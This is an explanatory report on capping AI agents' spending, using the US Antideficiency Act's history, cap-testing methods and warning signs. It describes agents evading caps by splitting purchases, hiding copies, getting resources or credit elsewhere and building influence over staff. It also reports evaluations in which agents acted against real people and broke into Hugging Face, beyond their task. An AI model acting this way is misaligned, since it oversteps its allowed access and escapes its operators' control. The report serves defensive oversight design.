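An approval rate near 100% could mean that the requests are good or that nobody reads them. The operator can find out by adding a few false requests that a careful reviewer should refuse, such as one for stock that the warehouse already has. If reviewers approve 17 out of 20 false requests, they aren't reviewing carefully enough. The enforcement layer has to ignore approvals of false requests so that no agent gets the money.

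Falling review time is another warning sign. Suppose each request should take ten minutes to review, but the log shows that a reviewer decided forty in 80 minutes. Each got two minutes, which is hardly enough time to open the records. Reviewers normally get somewhat faster with experience, so the operator should also check whether they are catching fewer of the false requests.

The timing of requests can show whether agents are using urgency to get approval. If most requests arrive in the last hour before a delivery deadline, even though spending records showed the shortage a day earlier, reviewers are deciding under time pressure that the agents could have avoided. A firm can require agents to ask while they still have a quarter of their budget left, and give those that ask late only enough to finish safely or stop.

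Temporary increases that reviewers keep renewing are easier to miss, because each renewal looks like a small decision. If weekly extensions have let the purchasing agent spend $3,000 a day for six months, its daily cap is really $3,000, and the firm should decide openly whether that is the right amount.

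## Appropriations ceilings and the US Antideficiency Act

The Antideficiency Act is a set of US laws that bar federal officials from committing the government to pay more than Congress has provided. The first version dates from 1870, so there is a long record of what happens when one institution caps what another spends. Operators of AI agents can learn from this record because agencies, like AI agents, choose their own steps towards a goal and can often give good reasons for wanting more money.

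### How agencies forced Congress to pay

Under the US Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only if Congress has passed an *appropriation*, a law that allows spending from public funds for a stated purpose. In the nineteenth century, agencies still ran up debts. Saturno explains in conference slides that some committed to paying more than they had, while others spent so quickly that their money couldn't last the year. They then asked Congress for the rest. The Congressional Research Service (2026) calls this a coercive deficiency, because Congress had to pay or let government services stop. Many of the people waiting to be paid had already done their work, and GAO notes that they had at least a moral right to the money, and sometimes a legal one.

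Some of the sums were small, such as the $800 that Congress paid in 1794 for extra work State Department clerks had done the year before. But in 1843, a congressman complained that Congress had given the Navy $1 million for certain work and that the Secretary had hired enough people to use up $2 million. Congress then had to appropriate more money or take the blame for dismissing the workers.

*The Federal Antideficiency Act at 150* (Candreva, 2019) traces how Congress tried to stop departments from overspending their appropriations. The 1870 law barred departments from spending more in a year than Congress had appropriated for that year, and from signing contracts for future payments above that amount. For decades, agencies ignored the law or found ways around it. In 1884, the Interior Department's Indian Office had no money to pay some temporary employees, who took their claims to Congress.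 Congress paid them but banned agencies from accepting "voluntary services" in future.

In the 1905 financial year, the Navy used up its appropriation in less than six months, partly because it had spent $500,000 on gun sights without permission, using money that normally went to ship maintenance. Congress then extended the Antideficiency Act from contracts to every kind of commitment, required agencies to spread their money over the year, and made violations a crime. Departments overused the waivers that the 1905 law allowed, so Congress restricted them in 1906. In 1950, Congress revised the rules for spreading the money and strengthened the penalties. Price (2022), in *Demise and Rebirth of Fiscal Heroism*, considers the Act a key part of why overspending by the executive declined.

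### Capping commitments before payment

Congress limits an appropriation by amount, purpose and time. For example, it might give an agency $120 million for food inspections in one financial year (October to September).

The Congressional Research Service distinguishes an *obligation*, a commitment that creates or could lead to a legal duty to pay, from an *expenditure*, the payment itself. An agency takes on an obligation when it signs a contract, awards a grant or has its employees work. Under section 1341 of title 31 of the US Code, an official may not obligate or spend more than the amount available, or commit the government before an appropriation exists, unless another law allows it. Unlike the debt limit, this cap applies to obligations, so it can stop an agency before any supplier has a claim.

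An agency can also violate the Act without exceeding its total appropriation. The Justice Department and GAO agree that money isn't "available" for a use the appropriation forbids, or beyond the amount it allows for a particular use. In one case in GAO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2026), the National Science Foundation had to notify Congress before spending more than $5,000 on its director's office, but it spent $38,667, mostly to cope with the pandemic, without doing so.

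GAO thinks that ignoring a restriction Congress enacted outside the appropriation itself violates the Antideficiency Act, which triggers the Act's penalties and reporting rules. The Justice Department thinks that ignoring such a restriction is illegal but doesn't violate the Act, so the penalties and reporting rules don't apply.

Before an agency uses its appropriation, the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) normally divides the money into parts, a step called *apportionment*. According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), OMB must divide money that has a fixed end date by time period, function or both, so that the agency doesn't run out early. Section 1517 forbids officials to exceed an apportionment, or any smaller limit that the agency's own rules set within it. In the terms used for AI agents, a one-year appropriation is a cumulative budget, and a quarterly apportionment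 adds a spending-rate limit.

### One quarter, step by step

Suppose OMB apportions the inspection agency's $120 million in four equal parts, so that the agency may obligate $30 million from October to December.

| Event | Obligated so far | Paid so far |
|---|---:|---:|
| The agency signs an $18 million contract for laboratory tests | $18 million | $0 |
| Employees earn $10 million and receive their pay | $28 million | $10 million |
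| The agency pays the laboratory's first bill, for $3 million | $28 million | $13 million |
| An official wants to order $5 million of vehicles | $33 million if the order goes ahead | $13 million |

The agency has paid out $13 million of the quarter's $30 million, but it can commit only $2 million more. If the official orders the vehicles anyway, the agency exceeds its apportionment by $3 million. This is true even if the bill doesn't arrive until March, and even though the agency has $90 million for the rest of the year.

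The official can wait until January or ask OMB to change the apportionment. If OMB moves $3 million from the last quarter to the first, the quarters become $33 million, $30 million, $30 million and $27 million. OMB can't raise the $120 million total. If the agency has obligated $119 million by September and then signs a $2 million contract, it violates section 1341, and only Congress can provide the extra $1 million.

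The agency can't get through December by asking its staff to work unpaid, either. Section 1342 bans voluntary services, except in emergencies that threaten life or property, because the workers might later expect Congress to pay them. The Justice Department allows unpaid work if no law fixes the worker's salary and the worker clearly has no later claim to payment. A firm could face the same problem if a supplier starts work for an AI purchasing agent on the promise of payment next month. The firm can protect itself by telling suppliers that it pays only for orders its enforcement layer has approved.

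The Act's prohibitions apply to individual officials. Anyone who violates them faces discipline, which can include suspension without pay or dismissal. A knowing and wilful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, up to two years in prison, or both. *Modernizing the Power of the Purse Statutes* (Pasachoff, 2024) explains that these risks give staff a reason to resist improper orders from above. The head of the agency must also report every violation immediately to the president and Congress, and send GAO a copy of the report.

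An AI agent has no salary or freedom to lose, so personal penalties can't replace a hard limit. Penalties could still deter the employees who set up an agent and are responsible for its cap.

### Income, gifts and old balances

The cap would achieve little if agencies could raise money elsewhere and spend it. Suppose the inspection agency sells old vehicles for $1 million. Under section 3302 of title 31, it generally has to pay the full amount into the Treasury, and its cap stays at $120 million. Congress can make exceptions, and it lets some agencies, such as the one that supervises national banks, charge fees to finance their work. Without an exception, an agency has to ask Congress before it can spend the money it earns.

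In the earlier example of a research group that reinvested its server earnings, the same rule would have kept the group's spending at $100 a day.

An agency also can't supplement one appropriation with another. If Congress has provided a specific sum for travel, the agency can't add money from its general budget when that sum runs out. It can move money between accounts only if a law permits it. It likewise needs legal authority to keep gifts, because otherwise a donor could pay for something that Congress had decided not to fund.

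Money left over at the end of an appropriation's period *expires*. For the next five years, the agency can use it only for commitments it made before the period ended. If the laboratory tests cost $18.5 million instead of $18 million, the agency can take the extra $500,000 from that year's leftover money, but it can't use that money for a new contract. After the five years, the Treasury cancels whatever remains. Balances from appropriations with no end date can last indefinitely.

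Agencies could once keep old balances much longer. Two years after an appropriation expired, the money set aside for its unpaid bills moved into a merged account, or "M account". This account had no end date and did not show which year the money came from. Agencies could also draw on old uncommitted money if earlier contracts cost more than expected. The Defense Department built up billions of dollars this way and could pay for contract changes without asking Congress for new money. A defence authorisation law passed in 1990 ended the system and introduced the five-year rule. Under that law, any money left in the M accounts was cancelled in September 1993.

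Some agencies still keep money past its end date. The Defense Acquisition University, which trains the military's purchasing staff, sent money for unspecified building repairs to a purchasing office in the federal prison system. That office "parked" the money until repair projects came up, but by then the money had expired. The violations totaled $4.9 million. An AI agent could do something similar by buying prepaid credits just before its budget ended.

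### What the violation reports show

Agencies have reported fewer than 30 violations each year since 2005, according to Pasachoff. GAO's compilation for fiscal year 2025 contains nine reports totaling about $6.0 billion.

Two of them account for 97% of that sum, and neither shows that money went missing. The Export-Import Bank, which finances purchases of US exports, approved a $5 billion loan for a gas project in Mozambique a few days before the end of the 2019 fiscal year. Its appropriation was large enough, but it had planned to ask for the apportionment the following year, so it exceeded its apportionment by $4.884 billion. Nearly five years later, it hadn't paid out any of the loan. The Department of Agriculture spent $951 million in receipts and reimbursements over several years without asking OMB to apportion them. Annual totals are therefore a poor measure of how much agencies overspent.

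A much smaller case, in the Army National Guard, is more relevant to anyone who sets caps. Guard units across the country could promise bonuses from a central fund. The computer system that tracked these promises broke down and was offline for much of 2021 and 2022, but the units kept making them. The Guard exceeded its appropriations by $60 million in the first year and $42 million in the second, less than 1% each time. It had an exact legal cap and a system for tracking promises, but nothing that stopped new ones when the system failed. The Board of Veterans Appeals had a similar problem on a smaller scale when a payment office paid $372,876 in back pay before anyone had checked whether the money was available.

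Candreva examined 228 violations that agencies reported between 2006 and 2017, totaling $9.9 billion. About half were in the Defense Department. For the eight agencies with more than three violations each, the violations amounted to 0.062% of their budgets. In the largest, NASA spent $1.6 billion before OMB had apportioned it, and OMB corrected this with a new apportionment. Violations were most common around the end of the financial year.

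Candreva concludes that the Act is effective against overspending but does little about waste. In 2017, the government made $57.2 billion in improper payments, such as benefits paid to the wrong people or in the wrong amount, while reported violations of the Act averaged $828 million a year.

These figures leave out violations that agencies didn't find or report. Candreva points out that one of the biggest was missing from GAO's database. For several years, the government paid health insurers billions of dollars under the Affordable Care Act, although Congress hadn't appropriated the money. The House of Representatives sued and won in federal court in 2016, but the court put its order on hold during the appeal. The two sides settled the following year, and nobody seems to have been disciplined.

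Reports also reach Congress late. For half of the violations Candreva could date, the report took more than four years to arrive, and for one it took 82 years. Of the 357 people whom agencies held responsible, 120 had left before the final report. Agencies demoted ten people, suspended eight and dismissed seven, but counselling was much more common. The only discipline described in the 2025 compilation is verbal counselling for one National Guard official.

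According to Pasachoff, there is no record that anyone has been prosecuted under the Act. The threat of prison may deter officials so well that prosecutors never need to carry it out. Officials may also have stopped taking the threat seriously, especially when their superiors order them to overspend.

### Emergencies and shutdowns

The Antideficiency Act has exceptions for urgent needs. Under the Feed and Forage Act of 1861, the military can order food, fuel, clothing, transport and medical supplies for the current year without enough money to pay for them. It has to tell Congress immediately and can't pay the bills until Congress provides the money. It used this power to commit $1.6 billion at the start of the Gulf War in 1990. The exception deliberately allows a small coercive deficiency because running out of fuel in a war would be worse.

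The Antideficiency Act's emergency exception lets work that protects life or property continue without an appropriation. In 1990, Congress added that the exception doesn't cover regular government work unless stopping that work would imminently threaten life or property. Prison guards can keep working, for example, but most office staff can't.

These exceptions matter most when Congress fails to pass appropriations on time. Until 1980, agencies mostly carried on and Congress approved their commitments afterwards. That year, the head of GAO and the Attorney General each concluded that the Act required agencies to stop most of their work. A hard limit therefore causes a shutdown when nobody renews the budget. The 2025 shutdown lasted 42 days and led to several disputes about what the government could still pay for.

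The money for soldiers' pay ran out on 1 October 2025. On 15 October, their next payday, the president told the Defense Department to use any available money with a reasonable connection to military pay. The department used unspent research funds, which *Here's Why the Pentagon Says It Can Pay Troops with Money Intended* (2025) describes as the budget for the military's next generation of technology. The department had begun the financial year with $382.4 billion that it could still commit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*.

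Normally, an agency can't pay for something from a general fund if Congress has provided a specific one. According to press reports, the White House argued in talking points that the specific fund no longer existed once it lapsed, so the department could use the research money. The Congressional Research Service describes this reasoning as apparently new. If it is correct, an agency whose appropriation ends can gain access to money that it couldn't have used while the appropriation was in force. An operator should therefore make sure that an AI agent whose budget expires can't draw on other accounts instead.

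The Internal Revenue Service kept processing tax payments during the shutdown, arguing that this protected government property. GAO had rejected the same argument in 2021, accepting that staff could keep the payments safe but not that they needed to process them.

The executive branch has also extended one agency's exception to other agencies that help it. During the 2018–19 shutdown, the government's ocean agency claimed an emergency exception to write rules limiting fish catches. The National Archives then published the rules, saying the ocean agency needed them published. GAO rejected both claims. If a firm exempted an AI agent from its cap in an emergency, the agent's helpers could claim the same exemption, so the firm should name every unit the exemption covers.

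In December 2025, the advocacy group Democracy Forward (2025) asked GAO to examine several payments made during the shutdown, including the soldiers' pay. GAO doesn't seem to have published a decision.

E&E News' *DOE spent money not appropriated by Congress* reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found hundreds of millions of dollars in the Energy Department's 2025 budget figures that didn't match what Congress had provided. GAO told the department to report a violation if it had committed or spent more than its appropriations.

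### The executive investigates itself

Congress sets the total, but the executive divides it into quarters, spends it, investigates violations and decides whether to prosecute. GAO can investigate too, but its findings don't bind the executive. Candreva could trace who discovered 129 of the violations. GAO discovered six, and the executive discovered the rest itself, mostly through finance staff, senior officials and internal auditors. This is encouraging evidence that the executive catches honest mistakes, which make up most of the reports, but much weaker evidence that it catches violations that senior officials want.

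Reporting also depends on the executive's cooperation. Older guidance in GAO's *Antideficiency Act Background* required an agency to report any violation that GAO found, even if the agency disagreed. In 2019, OMB told agencies that they needed to report such a finding only if they agreed with it after consulting OMB. The next administration reversed this.

In June 2020, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Farm Service Agency had illegally recalled staff to its county offices during the 2018–19 shutdown. The Department of Agriculture didn't report the $53 million violation until January 2025. GAO can sue an agency that refuses to hand over records, but only after two waiting periods of 20 days each, and the agency can delay the start of the first.

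OMB's control of apportionment also lets it influence how agencies use their money. It can attach footnotes to an apportionment, and officials who ignore them risk the Act's penalties. In 2019, OMB used footnotes to hold back military aid to Ukraine that Congress had approved. OMB's chief lawyer argued that the hold prevented spending that might conflict with the president's foreign policy. Pasachoff argues that Congress gave OMB the apportionment power to manage money efficiently, and that this power doesn't include a general power to make policy. A separate law, the Impoundment Control Act, restricts when the executive can spend less than Congress has provided.

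Until recently, outsiders could rarely see apportionments. In 2022, Congress required OMB to publish them online, and it made the requirement permanent in the appropriations law for 2023. OMB took the website down in March 2025, arguing that it revealed confidential deliberations. Two watchdog groups sued, and a federal judge ruled in July that the removal was illegal. OMB restored the site in August after an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling.

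A firm would have the same weakness if it let the team that runs its AI research group decide whether the group had broken its cap and whether to tell anyone. It can fix this more easily than Congress can, because it controls both the team and the records. It can set the gateway to send a report of every overrun directly to someone in another department, who can read the full log without asking the team. It can also require that person's approval for any change to how the budget is divided.

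## Testing a cap and finding what it leaves unlimited

An operator can check a cap by telling a harmless test unit to exceed it. The laboratory-supplies firm could set up a unit with a $10 cap, behind the same gateway and with the same kind of card as its real units. The unit would place $1 orders at a dummy shop that the firm runs, so the firm would get its money back.

| Test | Passing result |
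|---|---|
| Tell the unit to place 30 orders in a row | 10 go through, 20 fail, and an alert reaches someone within five minutes |
| Send 30 orders at the same moment | 10 go through |
| Have the unit start five copies and tell each to spend $10 | The unit and its copies spend $10 in all |
| Disconnect the gateway from its ledger for ten minutes | No orders go through |
| Revoke the unit's credentials while it is buying | The last charge comes within 60 seconds |
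| Pay the unit $5 from an unregistered account | The daily check reports the money |
| Start a small server that belongs to no budget | The daily check finds the server |

The firm should count the orders in the shop's own records, because a gateway that fails to block an order may also fail to log it. In the first test, an eleventh order would show that the cap lets too many through. If only seven went through, the cap would be wrongly blocking purchases. Khan looked for both faults in 160 runs with varying amounts of randomness and found neither in the software that reserves money before each call.

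The simultaneous orders must cost more than the cap in total, or the test can't reveal a flaw. A gateway that charges for orders only after they finish will let some extra ones through, and the firm should work out how many before the test. If the gateway handles five orders at a time, the unit could start five more $1 orders after spending $9, so total spending of up to $14 counts as a pass.

The firm can check that spending by an agent's copies also reduces the original agent's budget. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that runs agents and charges each action to the agent that took it and to every agent above it.

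Disconnecting the meter can leave requests half finished. Suppose the gateway has reserved $2 for each of three model requests. One never started, one finished at a cost of $0.40, and the outcome of the third is unknown. Under the rules in *Agent libOS*, the gateway should charge $0, $0.40 and $2. If it charged nothing for the unknown request, an agent could use the model for free by breaking the connection.

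Payments need a separate test because a ledger that fails after a payment can't reverse it. The firm can disconnect the ledger just after the unit sends a $1 order. Once reconnected, the ledger should still show the dollar as reserved, and the shop should have received only one order.

After revoking the credentials, the firm should measure both how long the unit can still send requests and how long charges continue. The test purchases should include a rented server, because it may keep costing money for days after the credentials are revoked.

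### How much a pass proves

Passing a test once is weak evidence that a cap has no rare faults. If a cap fails with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. After 30 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be about 10%. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 such runs.

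A program can place that many test orders overnight, but the runs have to differ in their prices, timing and number of copies. The firm should also repeat the tests after every change to the gateway, the model or the price list. Knight Capital's share counter stopped working after a change, and nobody had retested it.

A test unit follows instructions, so these tests don't show whether an agent could break into the gateway, and neither do those in Bounded Autonomy by Chen and colleagues. To find out, the firm can hire security testers or have a capable model attack the gateway with only the unit's permissions.

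A model that attacks systems needs to run on a closed network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access during a cyber evaluation so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), agents in a few runs used that access to take sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Before resuming them, it tightened the controls on internet access and began to monitor evaluations as they ran.

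### Signs that a cap is failing

Between tests, the firm can check its ordinary records for patterns such as use that clusters just below a limit. Suppose payments above $500 need a person's approval, and in one month the purchasing agent made 38 payments between $480 and $500 but only three between $460 and $480. Ordinary prices rarely cluster like that, so the agent may be splitting larger purchases.

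A unit that uses more than 95% of its cap on most days may need a higher cap, or it may spend whatever it gets. Lowering the cap by 10% for a week can help show which is true. If the unit completes the same amount of useful work, it probably didn't need the money that was cut.

Repeated refusals can also have different causes. An agent that sends the same $900 order 400 times is probably stuck in a retry loop. One that tries $900, then $700, then $500 is searching for the limit, and one that keeps trying new recipients may be looking for a way around it. A person should look into any of these.

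Income without a matching invoice may come from a customer the firm doesn't know about. The firm can find resources that no budget paid for by listing all its running servers, open accounts and stored copies of models each week and matching every item to a unit. Most unmatched servers will be ones that an employee forgot, but an agent's spare copy would look the same on the list.

A fall in metered use can also be a warning. If the research group delivers as many supplier comparisons as before but its metered token use drops by half, it may have become more efficient, or it may be getting tokens somewhere else.

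Cybersecurity agencies from five countries recommend including records of token use in an organisation's security monitoring. An unusual spike may mean someone is stealing data, they warn, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance*. They also describe "denial-of-tokens" attacks, in which outsiders use up an organisation's tokens or trip its rate limits to lock out legitimate users. A cap makes these attacks easier because the attacker only has to use up the cap. The agencies suggest reserving capacity for cyber defence and, when tokens run short, slowing routine work such as drafting emails before other work. An organisation can test this reserve by using up its public chatbot's cap and checking that its security agents still work.

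### Serious harm for less than a day's budget

A cap that passes every test may still allow serious harm, because some of the worst things an agent can do take few resources. The best recent figures come from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI uses to test models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to obtain a coded form of an administrator's password from the network's research section. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, although AISI hadn't planted a way in.

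The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run cost about $50.

The firm's purchasing agent may spend up to $2,000 a day, which would pay for eleven median runs if the agent can spend it on models. Apple's reported limit of $200 a day for some engineers would pay for one median run. The research group's cap of 50 million tokens for its whole project would have stopped the median run before it finished. The fastest run would have fit under that cap, since it used about 22 million tokens if its average price per token was the same.

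These costs are for attacking an easier target than a well-run company. AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections, nobody was responding to the attack, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against such use, which the public versions have. However, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models, which anyone can download, to have comparable abilities during 2027.

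Attacks have also been getting cheaper. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, reports that the best run by Claude Opus 4.6 with 100 million tokens cost about $80. It completed 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, an earlier AISI simulation of a small and weakly defended network. About eight months later, a complete attack on a much better defended network cost roughly twice as much.

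Persuasion is harder to price. At $10 per million tokens, writing 10,000 personal letters of 700 tokens each costs $70, but that figure doesn't show how many readers would change their minds.

An agent can also use resources that belong to someone else. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A cap on the compute OpenAI had assigned them could not have limited what they used on Hugging Face's systems.

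### What a cap still limits

Defenders of caps can reply that caps slow an attack down and limit how many copies take part and how much money the operator loses. If the research group could use only 20 million tokens in any 24 hours, the median Zero Energy run would take just over three days instead of 15 hours. If the group also kept up its normal work, which uses 15 million tokens a day, the attack would have 5 million a day and take about two weeks. A real company's security staff would have far more time to notice it.

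Caps also limit the number of attempts. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, according to AISI. At that rate, an attacker with the budget for one attempt has a 30% chance of success, while one with the budget for ten has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Willison (2026) cites Drew Breunig's similar observation that models did better in AISI's tests the more tokens they spent. Limiting attempts helps less against a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded in all 12 of its attempts on Zero Energy. Because one attempt is then enough, the cap can only limit how many networks the agent attacks.

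Slowing an attack can also make it harder to detect. At full speed, the median run would use nearly five times as many tokens as the group normally uses in a day, an obvious spike. Under the 20-million limit, the group's use would never rise more than a third above normal.

Critics can argue that a cap may do harm by reassuring people too much. A manager who knows that an agent can spend only $5 a day may conclude that it can do only $5 of damage, and give it access to the customer database without much thought. But a token count doesn't distinguish an attack from a supplier comparison that uses the same number of tokens. *Agent libOS* separates budgets from permissions, so a budget limits how much permitted work an agent can do but doesn't authorize any of it.

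This objection is a good reason not to rely on caps alone, but caps are still useful. Without one, the agent with access to the database could do the same damage and also run up an unlimited bill. The firm can reduce the false assurance by writing next to each cap the worst thing the unit could do with its first dollar. For an agent that can read the customer database, that might be publishing all 40,000 customers' details. A smaller budget wouldn't prevent that, so the firm has to restrict what the agent can read.

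### Means that no budget counts

Some of an agent's most useful means never appear in a ledger.

| Means | How an agent could gain it within its budget | What the firm can limit instead |
|---|---|---|
| Information | It copies 40,000 customer records in a few seconds | How many records it can read for each task |
| Access | It keeps using a sign-in that an employee saved | How long each credential works and what it opens |
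| Goodwill | It pays suppliers promptly until they ship $10,000 of goods on trust | Which orders suppliers may accept without the firm's approval |
| Influence over people | It gives an employee good advice for months, then asks for a favour | Whom it can contact and what staff may do at its request |

An agent can accumulate these means, as it can money, while its balance stays below its holding limit, and a nightly sweep can't collect them. The firm can cancel a sign-in, but it can't make a stranger forget a trade secret or an employee stop trusting the agent.

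An agent with no budget left can still get resources by asking a trusting supplier for credit or asking an employee to pay for a server. The firm should tell suppliers and employees that such requests need approval from a person, because the gateway won't detect resources obtained this way.

Some of these means can be counted, though only roughly. The firm could let the purchasing agent read at most 200 customer records a day and write to at most 50 outsiders. These limits would catch bulk copying and mass mailing, but they measure harm poorly, because one administrator's password can do more damage than 40,000 customer addresses.
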